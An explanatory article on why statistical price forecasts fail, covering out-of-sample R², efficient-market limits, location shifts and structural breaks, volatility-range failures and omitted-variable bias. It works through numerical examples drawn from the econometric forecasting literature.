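# Why statistical price forecasts fail when market conditions change or important variables are left out

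## What is a price forecast from past data, and what would count as a good one?

A statistical price forecast is an estimate of a future price, calculated from past data by a fixed rule. The rule may use only the price's own history, as when a currency trader extrapolates from last year's daily exchange rates. It may also use other data, such as dividends and interest rates for a stock market forecast. Investors, companies and central banks have used these forecasts for decades, and economists have spent about as long checking them against actual prices. The results are mostly disappointing. Two common explanations are that market conditions changed, so the relationships in the old data no longer held, or that the rule left out a variable that affects the price. Both explanations make sense only if the price was predictable to begin with, and most financial prices are barely predictable over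 days or months. We therefore need to know how accurate a forecast could have been before we can explain why it failed.

### Prices, returns and three simple models

Let Pₜ stand for the price at the end of month t. The return over the following month is the percentage change in the price,

rₜ₊₁ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) / Pₜ,

plus any dividend or interest that the owner receives. A share that goes from 100 to 103 has returned 3%. Work on the stock market mostly tries to forecast the equity premium, which is the return on the market minus the return on short-term government debt. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put its average for the United States at 4.85% a year between 1872 and 2005, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 17.79%. So an ordinary year's surprise is more than three times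 as large as the thing most investors are hoping to earn.

The simplest forecast of all is that nothing will happen:

P̂ₜ₊ₕ = Pₜ,

where the hat marks a forecast and h is the number of months ahead. This is the no-change forecast. It is the best one possible if the price follows a random walk, Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + eₜ₊₁, in which every step e is independent of the steps before it and averages zero. Robert Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, also describes a version "with drift", where the steps average something other than zero and the forecast climbs or falls by that amount each period. On a true random walk, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out, any model that beats the no-change forecast does so by luck. Real prices are close enough to random walks to make it an awkward opponent. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of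 the field's theory and practice, the great majority of professional stock forecasters do worse than someone who simply names today's price, and economic models of exchange rates have a similar history.

An autoregressive model allows the recent past to matter. It forecasts the next return from the last p returns:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = a + b₁rₜ + b₂rₜ₋₁ + … + bₚrₜ₋ₚ₊₁.

Take a single lag, with a = 0.5% and b = 0.07. After a month in which the price rose 4%, the model forecasts a return of 0.78%; after a fall of 4%, it forecasts 0.22%. This is a univariate model, since the series is its own only predictor. A predictive regression brings in something else, x, whose value the forecaster knows beforehand:

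rₜ₊₁ = a + b·xₜ + eₜ₊₁.

For the stock market, x might be the ratio of dividends to prices, an interest rate or the inflation rate. In both models, a and b are estimated from past data. The standard method is least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over that data.

### Why fitting a model assumes that the future resembles the sample

Least squares does not guarantee that the a and b of the last thirty years will be the a and b of next year. Statisticians express the needed assumption through the idea of stationarity. A series is stationary if its average, its spread and the correlations between its neighbouring values stay the same over time. Hendry and Pretis call such a series ahistorical in *All Change!*, because someone who saw an unlabelled stretch of it could not tell which decade it came from. Most series that people care about are not stationary. In one of their examples,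 the average age at death in London was around 45 in the 1860s and is now closer to 80, so even a careful fit to Victorian records would not have produced a usable forecast for today.

Price levels are not stationary either, even in a market whose structure never changes. In a random walk, each shock stays in the price permanently, so the range of possible prices keeps widening over time. The usual remedy is to work with changes instead of levels. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* explains that most statistical forecasting methods assume some such transformation will make the series roughly stationary. Hendry and Pretis report that when levels are used instead, two unrelated series that both accumulate past shocks will show a "significant" correlation about 70% of the time, under a test that should give a false positive only 5% of the time. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling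 our Changing World*, illustrate this by using the British retail price index to "explain" atmospheric carbon dioxide. The levels fit closely even though the changes are unrelated.

Taking changes removes only the non-stationarity that comes from accumulated shocks. The average return can still change, and so can the way returns respond to interest rates. Castle and Hendry treat sudden shifts of this kind as a separate problem, and it is the one that matters for most of what follows.

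### Why a chart of forecast against actual price misleads

Suppose a share trades near 100 and moves by about 1% a day, up or down with equal odds. The no-change forecast then misses by about 1 point a day. On a chart, a year of these daily forecasts nearly coincides with the actual price. Over 250 trading days, a random walk moves far enough that the no-change forecast typically accounts for about 98% of the variation in the price level. But the forecast predicts a change of zero every day, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to buy or sell.

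If a forecast uses today's price as its prediction for tomorrow, its line on a chart is just the price line moved one day to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that it looks accurate because the eye picks up the horizontal gap between the two lines, which is always one day, whereas the error is the vertical gap. Even a more elaborate model, such as a neural network trained to predict tomorrow's price from past prices, will mostly learn to repeat today's price, and its chart will look just as impressive. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that many machine-learning papers use such plots, for a handful of series, as proof that a method works.

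A chart can also make a good forecast look bad. If a forecaster makes the no-change forecast once, in January, for every day of the coming year, the chart shows a flat line that looks broken. If the price follows a random walk, that line is still the best forecast anyone could have made in January. A plot of actual returns against predicted returns is less misleading. There, the no-change forecast appears as a column of points at zero, because it always predicts a return of zero.

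### Out-of-sample R²

A fair score needs two things: errors on returns that the model had not seen, and a benchmark. The first matters because a model with enough variables can fit any past. To judge a model out of sample, the forecaster fits it on the data up to some month, forecasts the next month, records the error, then moves on a month and does it again. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, summarise the result as

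R² (out of sample) = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²,

where r̂ₜ is the model's forecast and r̄ₜ is the average of all returns up to the month before. The statistic is the share by which the model's squared errors fall short of the benchmark's. Zero means a tie, and a negative value means that the forecaster would have done better to ignore the model.

The historical average is the natural benchmark for stocks because they rise over the long run. Economists usually use the no-change forecast for currencies, which means forecasting a return of zero. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on an open-source forecasting application, describes a procedure that compares every model with either the random walk or the past average, whichever performs better on the training data alone.

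Here is the arithmetic for four invented months, with returns in per cent and a historical average that, for simplicity, stays at 1%.

| Month | Actual return | Historical average | Model's forecast | Squared error of the average | Squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 9 | 10.24 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.61 |
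| Sum | | | | 26 | 25.50 |

The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 25.50/26, or 1.9%. The model got the direction right in three months out of four, but its errors are still nearly as large as those of the plain average. The score is also sensitive to small changes in a single forecast. If the model had forecast 0.5% in the third month instead of 0.8%, its squared errors would have summed to 27.51 and the R² would have been −5.8%. Four months are far too few to judge a model, but with real returns the same sensitivity persists over much longer periods.

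Campbell and Thompson, drawing on Clark and West, note that if returns are unpredictable, a model's expected out-of-sample R² is slightly below zero. The model has to estimate a coefficient that the benchmark doesn't use, and the estimate adds noise. A score of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence in the model's favour.

### Why competition leaves little to predict

If a share reliably rose by 1% on the first Monday of each month, traders who noticed would buy on the Friday before. Their buying would push up Friday's price, and the Monday rise would soon disappear. This is the core of the efficient-market argument, which holds that prices already reflect the information people can trade on. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*, a paper on market timing, traces the idea that price changes are unpredictable back at least to 1900, when Bachelier proposed that stock prices follow a random walk.

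Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, argue that a stable pattern is unlikely to last because it will "self-destruct" once many investors discover it. Even if the wider economy did not change, the search for patterns would therefore leave returns hard to predict, and the relations between returns and their predictors would change as traders found them and exploited them until they disappeared.

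Some predictability is consistent with this argument. A pattern can survive if profiting from it would cost more in trading than it earns. A pattern can also survive if it reflects risk. If investors demand a higher return for holding shares in frightening times, returns after those times will be higher on average, even if traders haven't overlooked an easy profit. Predictability also depends on the horizon. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013*, stated that there is no way to predict stock and bond prices over the next few days or weeks, but that it is "quite possible to foresee the broad course" over three to five years. The claim about longer horizons is more contested. Welch and Goyal, who also tested five-year forecasts, concluded that most of the models they examined were unstable or even spurious.

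### When a tiny R² is worth having

If competition keeps R² small, a small R² is no disgrace, and Campbell and Thompson worked out what one is worth. They split the return in excess of the safe interest rate into three parts,

rₜ₊₁ = μ + xₜ + eₜ₊₁,

where μ is the long-run average, xₜ is the part that a forecaster can see coming (it averages zero) and eₜ₊₁ is the part that nobody can. R² is the variance of x as a share of the variance of x and e together. Their investor likes a high expected return, dislikes variance, and weighs one against the other with a risk-aversion number γ.

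An investor who cannot see x holds the same share of wealth in stocks every month and earns an average excess return of S²/γ. Here S is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return on stocks divided by its standard deviation. An investor who can see x holds more stocks when x is high and fewer when it is low, and earns (S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)). Subtract the first from the second, divide by the first, and γ drops out. The proportional gain from seeing x is

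(R² / (1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²) / S²).

The gain therefore depends on the size of R² relative to the squared Sharpe ratio, which is tiny over a single month, so even a small R² can matter. With S = 0.11 and an R² of 0.5%, the first factor is 0.00503 and the second is 83.6, so the investor's expected excess return rises by about 42%. Campbell and Thompson found a similar result in data going back to 1871. The monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, and one predictor, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.43% once they had ruled out implausible coefficients and forecasts. They put the gain at 36%.

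A forecast with an R² of 0.5% is barely useful for predicting direction. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.07, the same as the autoregressive coefficient in the earlier example. If returns followed a bell curve around zero, the forecast would get the sign right about 52 times in 100. The profit comes from being right slightly more often than wrong over many months, and from betting more when the signal is stronger.

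Some of the 42% is also compensation for extra risk, since the informed investor sometimes holds a lot of stock. To account for this risk, Campbell and Thompson computed what an investor with a γ of three would pay for the forecasts, with no short-selling and at most 150% of wealth in stocks. Gains worth half a percentage point a year were common before trading costs, which is enough to be useful to a pension fund but too small to see on a chart.

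The formula also helps identify implausibly good claims. A monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's expected excess return roughly tenfold, though it would count as weak in most sciences. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with large R² "too profitable to believe" and say they should be viewed with suspicion. Somewhat larger values are credible at longer horizons, because the squared Sharpe ratio also grows with the horizon.

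### Breaks, regimes and location shifts

So far the market has stood still. To see what it means for conditions to change, take a series that depends on three numbers:

yₜ = μ + b(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ.

Here μ is the long-run mean, b measures how much of the last deviation from the mean carries over, and the shocks e have variance σ². A structural break is a lasting change in μ, b or σ². A regime is a period between breaks, when all three stay roughly the same. A location shift is a structural break in which μ changes.

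Castle and Hendry illustrate the location shift with a series whose mean jumps from 0 to 2. Suppose the jump comes at period 21, b is zero and the shocks have a variance of 1 throughout. A forecaster who estimated the mean from the first twenty periods will keep forecasting roughly 0. The average squared error will rise from about 1 before the shift to about 5 after it, and nearly all the forecasts after the shift will be too low. Economists call it forecast failure when errors are this much larger than the forecaster expected from the fit to past data.

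In their second example, the break raises the variance of the series from 1 to 6 but leaves the mean unchanged. The central forecast is still right on average, but any margin of error around it is much too narrow. A single terrible month is not a break if the series goes back to behaving as before, but in the first month nobody can tell it apart from a real location shift.

### Three ways to be wrong

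A forecast can be poor for three different reasons. Little of the price's movement may have been predictable, in which case the errors are large from the start, and about as large as the model's fit implied. The relations the model relies on may have changed, so that a model that used to work no longer does. Or the model may leave out a variable that influences the price, which makes its errors larger than necessary, though they need not grow over time.

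The three are hard to separate in actual data. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their article, Campbell and Thompson showed that a variable that truly predicts returns, with a constant coefficient, is still quite likely to do badly out of sample for an extended period. Suppose a signal has a true monthly R² of 0.5%, shocks are normally distributed, and the forecaster knows the signal's coefficient exactly. By a rough calculation, the forecaster will still do worse than the historical average in about one ten-year period out of three, so a bad decade does not show that anything has changed.

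A change in market conditions also doesn't have to produce a decade of poor forecasts. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to vary. For instance, a shift that hurts the model and its benchmark equally leaves the out-of-sample R² unchanged. This is one reason formal tests for breaks cannot by themselves establish whether a model forecasts well. Rossi lists outside shocks, changes in the economy, weak predictors, and forecasters' own attempts to exploit what they find as reasons why the predictability of asset prices comes and goes.

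The effect of a missing variable can also be hard to distinguish from a changed relation. Castle and Hendry note that a break can appear in a model because something it omits has shifted. For example, a model of the wheat price in an importing country might leave out freight costs. As long as freight costs stay near their usual level, the model's constant term absorbs their effect and the omission does little harm. If freight costs then double and stay there, the wheat price settles at a higher level, and anyone looking only at the wheat series sees a location shift with no apparent cause.

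## Why do forecasts fail when an average level shifts?

A model fitted to wheat prices before freight costs doubled will keep forecasting too low for as long as it is in use. Most other faults in a model don't have this effect. A forecaster can leave out a relevant variable, or miss a change in how quickly prices react to news, and still be right on average. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, explain the difference by splitting the forecast error into its possible sources. Some sources bias the forecasts, so that the errors no longer average zero, while the rest only make the errors larger.

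### Where the errors come from

Take again the series yₜ = μ + b(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ, where μ is the mean and b the slope. A forecaster knows μ and b exactly and uses them at date t. Immediately afterwards they change to μ* and b*. The next error, actual minus forecast, is

yₜ₊₁ − ŷₜ₊₁ = (1 − b*)(μ* − μ) + (b* − b)(yₜ − μ) + eₜ₊₁.

The term containing μ* − μ comes from the shift in the mean. It is constant and enters every later forecast with the same sign until somebody changes the model.

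The part that contains b* − b comes from the change in dynamics, and it depends on where y is relative to its mean. Suppose the mean stays at 50 while b falls from 0.8 to 0.4. When y is 55, the old model forecasts 54 but y moves to 52 on average, so the forecast is 2 too high. When y is 45, the old model forecasts 46 but y moves to 48 on average, so the forecast is 2 too low. Since y is above its mean about as often as below it, these errors cancel out over time, though each one still makes a forecast less accurate.

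Real forecasters don't know μ and b, may have the wrong equation, and may start from a poor measurement of y. When they add these problems, Clements and Hendry count seven sources of forecast error.

| Source of error | Does it bias the forecasts? | Does it widen the errors? |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run mean shifts | Yes, in every period | Not by itself |
| The dynamics shift but the mean does not | No | Yes |
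| The model has the wrong mean, for instance because it averages over an old shift | Yes | Not by itself |
| The model has the wrong dynamics, or lacks a variable whose own average is steady | No | Yes |
| The forecaster has to estimate the coefficients | Rarely | Slightly, and less with more data |
| The latest value of y is mismeasured | Yes, if the mistakes lean one way | Yes |
| New shocks arrive | No | Yes, unavoidably |

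Errors in the starting data matter little for a share or a currency, because its latest price can be observed directly. They matter more for predictors such as inflation or GDP, which statisticians revise after first publishing them. If the first published figure is 5 too high and the coefficient b is 0.8, the next forecast is 4 too high.

The claim about dynamics is perhaps the least intuitive in the table. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, also found that, for autoregressive models in general, breaks in the slopes or in the variance of the shocks need not bias forecasts. Such breaks are hard to detect, too. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated two series that depended on each other's past. Halfway through 120 observations, three of the four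 slopes changed sign, while both means stayed at zero. Over 1,000 trials, a standard test for constant coefficients detected these changes less than 25% of the time, even at the most favourable point in the sample.

### One shift, period by period

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, studied a change that is easy to follow by hand. Stripped of its random shocks, the series obeys

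yₜ = 10 + 0.8yₜ₋₁,

so its mean is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. Then 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the 10 stays as it was. The new mean is 10/(1 − 0.4), or 16.7. The change is to the dynamics, but because the constant is not zero it drags the mean down too. The table follows the expected path from 50, with a fresh forecast for each period made one period earlier.

| Period after the change | Actual | Old model's forecast | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
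|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 | 30.0 | −8.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 | 22.0 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 | 18.8 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| Eventually | 16.7 | 23.3 | −6.7 | 16.7 | 0 |

In the first period both forecasts miss by 20, because neither contains information about a change that has not happened yet. No method based on past data avoids that error. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that British inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022, but it was 9.2%. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, from the Economics Observatory, opens with this example.

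From the second period on, the two forecasts part ways. To see why the old model's errors never disappear, write its forecast as

ŷₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.2(50 − yₜ).

The model starts from the latest value and adds a fifth of the gap between that value and 50. This was correct while the mean was 50. Once the series has settled at 16.7, the gap is 33.3, so the model forecasts a rise of 6.7. The series stays at 16.7, and the model forecasts the same rise again. It repeats this error every period because the 50 is a constant in the equation and no term responds to past errors.

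The no-change forecast does not use the old mean of 50. It misdescribes this series both before and after the change, because it ignores the pull towards the mean. But Clements and Hendry point out that the latest observation already reflects every break and every missing variable, whether or not the forecaster knows about them, so a forecast that repeats it is at most one period out of date. In the example, each error is 0.4 times the one before, so the forecast recovers quickly. If the mean had fallen to 16.7 because the constant dropped from 10 to 3.3, with the slope still at 0.8, each error would be 0.8 times the last and the recovery would take longer. In that case, the old model would miss by 6.7 in every period from the first onwards.

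The old model's errors grow as it is used to forecast further ahead. Starting from 16.7, its forecasts are 23.3 for the next period, then 28.7, then 32.9, and so on back up towards 50. If a forecaster repeats this every period and plots the results, the forecasts appear as a row of lines rising from a flat series. Economics Observatory calls this a hedgehog graph and shows a real example. In it, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, kept projecting that productivity would grow at its pre-2008 rate long after it had stopped doing so.

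Refitting the model to newer data helps indirectly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, show that when the sample contains an unmodelled shift, least squares pushes the estimated slope towards 1. Because the model has a single mean, it fits a lasting shift as a very weak tendency to return to that mean. As the slope nears 1, the 0.2 in the formula above shrinks towards zero and the model's forecasts approach the no-change forecast.

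### When the old model is still the better choice

The no-change forecast repeats the latest shock along with the latest value, which adds an error that doesn't appear in the table because the table leaves out the shocks. Before the change, this makes the average squared error of the no-change forecast about 11% larger than the model's. After the change, which forecast is more accurate depends on how large the model's bias of 6.7 is relative to the shocks. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the no-change forecast is much more accurate once the series has settled. If their standard deviation is above about 14, the old model has the smaller average squared error even though its forecasts are permanently too high.

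Someone who drops a model after a shift is also assuming that the shift will last, but the old conditions may come back. Hendry and Mizon restored the slope to 0.8 after five periods. From then on, the old model's forecasts were right again on average, while a no-change forecast would have been 6.6 too low, then 5.3, then 4.2, as the series climbed back towards 50.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reports one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual British GDP growth for the 14 quarters from the start of 2008, a period that includes the financial crisis. Forecasts from an autoregressive model were too high by 1.13 percentage points on average, while no-change forecasts were too high by only 0.11. Yet their typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) were nearly the same, at 1.65 and 1.61 points. The no-change forecast removed nearly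 all the bias, but noise and its one-quarter lag offset almost all of the resulting gain in accuracy.

Castle and colleagues found no forecast failure for unemployment between 2009 and 2014. A model that used past unemployment and the gap between interest rates and economic growth had a typical error of 0.79 points, against 1.00 for the no-change forecast. Six annual forecasts are weak evidence, but the result fits the theory. GDP growth had undergone a location shift and unemployment had not, so switching from the model to the no-change forecast removed a large bias only for GDP growth. The switch did not reduce the typical error for either variable.

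### Changing almost everything except the mean

Hendry and Mizon tested the theory by breaking a simulated model in different ways and checking which breaks mattered for its forecasts. Their artificial series depended on its own previous value, with a slope of 0.8, and on an outside variable z, with a coefficient of 1. The shocks had a variance of 1. They generated 50 observations, halving the slope after the fortieth and restoring it five periods later, and forecast the last ten observations one step at a time.

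They began with a constant of zero and a z that averaged zero, so the series had a mean of zero whatever the slope. Estimating the coefficients instead of using their true values made almost no difference. Dropping z from the model made the forecasts clearly worse, but their errors stayed well within the margin the model implied. Halving the slope had only a slight effect, whether or not the model included z.

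Then they set the constant to 10 and again halved the slope, which is the change worked through above. This time the forecasts failed badly, even though the model had been correct in every respect up to the break. The series fell sharply from around 50, and each of the first five forecasts was higher than the value just before it. Hendry and Mizon got almost the same result with a constant of zero and a z that averaged 10, which also puts the mean at 50 before the break and 16.7 after it. These forecasts used the true future values of z, the outside influence, but that did not help because the series now responded differently to its own past, which had shifted its mean.

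In the most striking case, the ten forecasts showed no sign of failure even though nearly everything about the model was wrong. The model left out z, which averaged 10, and at the break the slope fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the constant rose from 10 to 50. But the mean stayed at 100, since it was (10 + 10)/(1 − 0.8) before the break and (50 + 10)/(1 − 0.4) after it.

Each of these pictures rests on a single random draw, so they illustrate the algebra but don't independently prove it. The last case also depends on two large changes offsetting each other so closely, which would rarely happen in a real economy. Still, it shows that the number of parameters that have changed is a poor guide to how badly forecasts will fail. Hendry and Mizon show that different combinations of changes in the constant, the slope and the effect of z can produce almost the same fall in the series, so forecasters can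 infer from a run of bad forecasts that the mean has moved, but not why. A run of good forecasts doesn't prove that the model is right either.

### What this means for prices

Clements and Hendry developed this theory mainly for macroeconomic data (*Forecasting with Breaks*, 2006). Prices are noisier. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) reports that monthly returns on the British stock market, in excess of the safe interest rate, averaged 0.59% between 1952 and 2003, with a standard deviation of 5.49%.

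If that average halves, a forecaster who keeps predicting 0.59% will be too high by about 0.3 percentage points a month on average. The average squared error rises by only about 0.3% of its previous size, too little to see on a chart. Even someone who knew the exact old average and the date of the change would need more than a century of monthly returns to expect the gap to reach two standard errors. The loss still matters to an investor, because an out-of-sample R² of 0.5% was worth having and this loss is more than half as large.

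According to the break-point study, the noise in stock returns makes a break "extremely difficult" to detect. The method detected a break in British returns at the start of 1975, but only because the excess return jumped from about 0.5% one month to 53% the next, a change of nearly ten standard deviations.

Repeating the latest value worked well in the example, but it doesn't help with returns. A forecast that next month's return will equal last month's adapts to a new average immediately, but it also includes all of last month's shock, which roughly doubles the average squared error. That increase far outweighs the benefit of removing a bias of 0.3 points.

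A shift in an average level can cause much larger errors in a model that forecasts prices from their valuation. Such a model predicts that when shares are expensive relative to earnings, their price will fall back towards a normal multiple of earnings. Clements and Hendry explain that growth rates are small, so a change in their average is usually small too, whereas the level towards which a model corrects can be large and can change a lot.

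In an invented market, shares have averaged 15 times earnings, and a model forecasts that a fifth of any gap from that average will close each year. The normal multiple then rises permanently to 25. With the market at 25, the model forecasts 23 for next year, a fall of 8% relative to earnings. A year later the market is still at 25, and the forecast is still 23. This bias of 8 points a year is more than twice the bias of about 3.6 points from the halved average return in the earlier example, and about five times as large when squared. At a horizon of ten years, the model forecasts a multiple of about 16. An investor who trusted these forecasts would have stayed out of a market that was not expensive by its new standards.

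Annual returns vary so much that, even in this example, it could take about twenty years of data to establish the bias. For most of that time, the investor could reasonably believe that the market was just slow to return to normal. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether a real market's normal valuation has changed permanently.

### Why stated ranges can fail too

Forecasters often attach a range to a forecast, such as an interval that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. In finance, the width usually comes from a model of volatility, because markets have calm and turbulent spells. The standard ones belong to a family called GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). In its simplest form, the forecast variance v of the next return is

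vₜ₊₁ = V + a(eₜ² − V) + c(vₜ − V),

where V is the long-run variance and eₜ² is the latest squared surprise. A large surprise raises the forecast variance, which then drifts back towards V. This has the same structure as the model that drifted back towards 50, and both Clements and Hendry and Hendry and Mizon include GARCH among the models that fail when the mean they return to has shifted.

Suppose daily returns have had a long-run standard deviation of 1%, so V is 1, and suppose a is 0.05 and c is 0.90. The standard deviation then doubles to 2% and stays there, which makes the true variance 4. On the first day, the model's 95% range still runs from about −2% to +2% and has only about a 67% chance of containing the return. The large surprises that follow widen the range, but the model keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old V, so the forecast variance settles around 2.5 instead of 4.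 The 95% range then contains roughly 88% of returns, so breaches are more than twice as frequent as they should be. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) makes the related point that forecasts can deteriorate just because the variance of the outcome has risen, even when a predictor's effect stays exactly the same.

Refitting a volatility model across such a jump distorts the estimate of c. *Adaptive pointwise estimation in time-inhomogeneous conditional heteroscedasticity models* (2009) reports that a change in the level of volatility within the sample pushes this estimate very close to 1, and that the same happens in simulated data with a break. With c that high, the forecast variance hardly returns to V. The model adjusts better to a lasting change, but its ranges will stay too wide long after a brief panic has ended.

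## What does leaving out an influential variable do to a forecast?

When freight costs doubled in the wheat example, the model without them forecast too low from then on. This suggests that the forecaster should have included freight costs. Similarly, people often argue that a model of financial prices must forecast badly if it leaves out interest rates, government policy and the flow of money into and out of the market, because all of these move prices.

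Leaving out an influential variable does not necessarily make a forecast worse. A variable can affect a price without helping to predict it. If it does help, another variable already in the model may provide much of the same information. Any remaining effect may only increase the spread of the errors, which is a smaller problem than forecasts that are consistently too low. Adding the variable helps only if the forecaster knows its value in time and can estimate its effect well.

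### Moving a price and predicting it

When a currency reacts quickly to interest rate changes, those changes can cause a large share of its price movements but be of almost no use in predicting them. Suppose a central bank unexpectedly raises rates in the middle of the month and the currency gains 2% within the hour. A regression of monthly currency returns on the same month's rate changes will show a strong relation. But at the start of the month the rise hasn't happened yet, and by the end the currency has already moved. Had traders expected the rise, the currency would have moved even earlier.

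Hendry (2008) argues in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* that an outcome is predictable only relative to some body of information, and only if its causes are already at work when the forecast is made. Even the right information may not be enough, because a variable can affect the outcome in a complicated, non-linear way that nobody has worked out.

So the argument needs a variable that really does predict the price. Grant it one, and call it z.

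### How one variable stands in for another

Let y be the outcome and x the variable that the forecaster does use. The true relation is

y = βx + γz + e,

where β and γ are fixed and the shock e averages zero whatever the values of x and z. In the past data, z has tended to move with x:

z = δx + u,

where u averages zero and is unrelated to x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

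y = (β + γδ)x + (γu + e).

With enough data, a least-squares regression of y on x alone gives a slope of β + γδ instead of β. Economists call the difference, γδ, omitted-variable bias.

If y = 2x + 3z and z equals 0.5x on average, a regression on x alone gives a slope of 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. When x is 2, it forecasts 7. This forecast is right on average, because z averages 1 when x is 2, so y averages 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

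The word "bias" refers to the estimated effect of x, not to the forecast. Raising x by 1 while holding z still would raise y by 2, so anyone who expected a rise of 3.5 would be badly wrong. But a forecaster who sees only x wants to know what y usually is when x is 2, and 3.5 is the correct slope for that.

The omission still makes the forecast less accurate, because γu is now part of the error. If e has a variance of 4 and u a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 4 to 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, and the typical error from 2 to 3.6. Hendry derives the same result for systems with many variables, where the forecasts stay unbiased but become less precise. The forecaster can expect errors of this size, because they were just as large in the data used to fit the model. When the shocks are very large, as they are in monthly returns, the loss of accuracy is hard to notice. With a shock variance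 of 400 instead of 4, the same omission raises the average squared error by about 2%.

### When the stand-in stops working

All this depends on z continuing to follow x as it did before. The table compares the forecast from x alone with the average outcome in three situations: the original one, one where the link between x and z has changed from 0.5 to −0.5, and one where the link is still 0.5 but the mean of z has risen by 2.

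| x | Forecast from x alone | Average outcome, original link | Average outcome, link reversed | Average outcome, mean of z up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −7 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

After the link reverses, the forecast at x = 2 is 7 and the average outcome is 1. At x = −2 the error is just as large in the other direction, so if x averages zero, the errors cancel out over time. But if x averages 2, the reversal also lowers the mean of z from 1 to −1, and the forecasts are too high by 6 on average. When the mean of z rises by 2, every forecast is too low by 6, whatever the value of x.

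Although the equation y = 2x + 3z held throughout, an analyst who regresses y on x alone and tests for breaks will find one, and may then look for a change in how the market works. Including z in the regression gives stable coefficients and no break. Whether a market has entered a new regime therefore depends partly on which variables the analyst has measured.

Suppose that in ordinary times, higher interest rates attract foreign money, and both push a currency up. A model that includes only the interest rate attributes the whole rise to it. Then, in a crisis, the central bank raises rates because money is leaving. The model forecasts that the currency will rise, but it falls, even though the effects of interest rates and money flows haven't changed.

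The regression would give the stand-in, x, a slope of 1.5 even if x had no effect of its own and y were 3z. Hendry warns that a variable like this can look statistically significant for years and then bias the forecasts once its behaviour changes.

### When omission makes forecasts fail systematically

Real models usually include the recent past of y as well, and several things may change at once. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, worked out what leaving z out adds to the errors in that case. An open model takes some of its variables from outside, as when a central bank forecasts inflation using somebody else's forecast of the oil price. With one outcome and one outside variable, it is

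yₜ = a + byₜ₋₁ + γzₜ + eₜ.

Let m be the mean of z and μ the mean of y. Then a, b, γ and m all change without warning, to a*, b*, γ* and m*. A forecaster who includes z, and who even knows its next value, will make an average error (actual minus forecast) of

(a* − a) + (b* − b)μ + (γ* − γ)m*.

A forecaster who has never heard of z will make an average error of

(a* − a) + (b* − b)μ + (γ* − γ)m* + γ(m* − m).

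The average errors of the two forecasts differ only by γ(m* − m), the old coefficient of the missing variable z times the shift in its mean. In the earlier example, this was 3 × 2 = 6. If the mean of z has not changed, both forecasts have the same average error, even if its coefficient has changed. The forecast without z will generally have more widely scattered errors, but this was already true before the break.

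Suppose a = 0, b = 0.8 and γ = 1, and the mean of z rises from 10 to 12 while everything else stays the same. The mean of y then rises from 50 to 60. If the forecaster leaves out z but also estimates b as 0.8, every one-month forecast from the shift onward will be 2 too low on average until the forecaster changes the model. A twelve-month forecast made just before the shift will be 9.3 too low on average. If the model included z and the forecaster knew its future values, all these forecasts would be unbiased.

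Leaving out z can also reduce the forecast error. Suppose γ is 3 and the mean of z rises by 2 while the constant a falls by 6, perhaps because a government offsets the change in z with another measure. The mean of y doesn't change, so on average forecasts without z are still right, but forecasts with z are 6 too high.

### A simulation with and without the variable

Hendry and Mizon checked the algebra on artificial data by raising a slope from 0.5 to 0.75. The forecasts held up when the series had a mean of zero and failed when the change moved its mean from 10 to 20. Their similar 2012 simulation, which halved a slope, later showed the same pattern.

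In their simulation, Hendry and Mizon made each set of forecasts twice, once without z and once with its true future values, an advantage Meese and Rogoff also gave the exchange-rate models they tested. Leaving z out widened the forecast intervals, but the forecasts failed in the same cases and to much the same extent with or without it.

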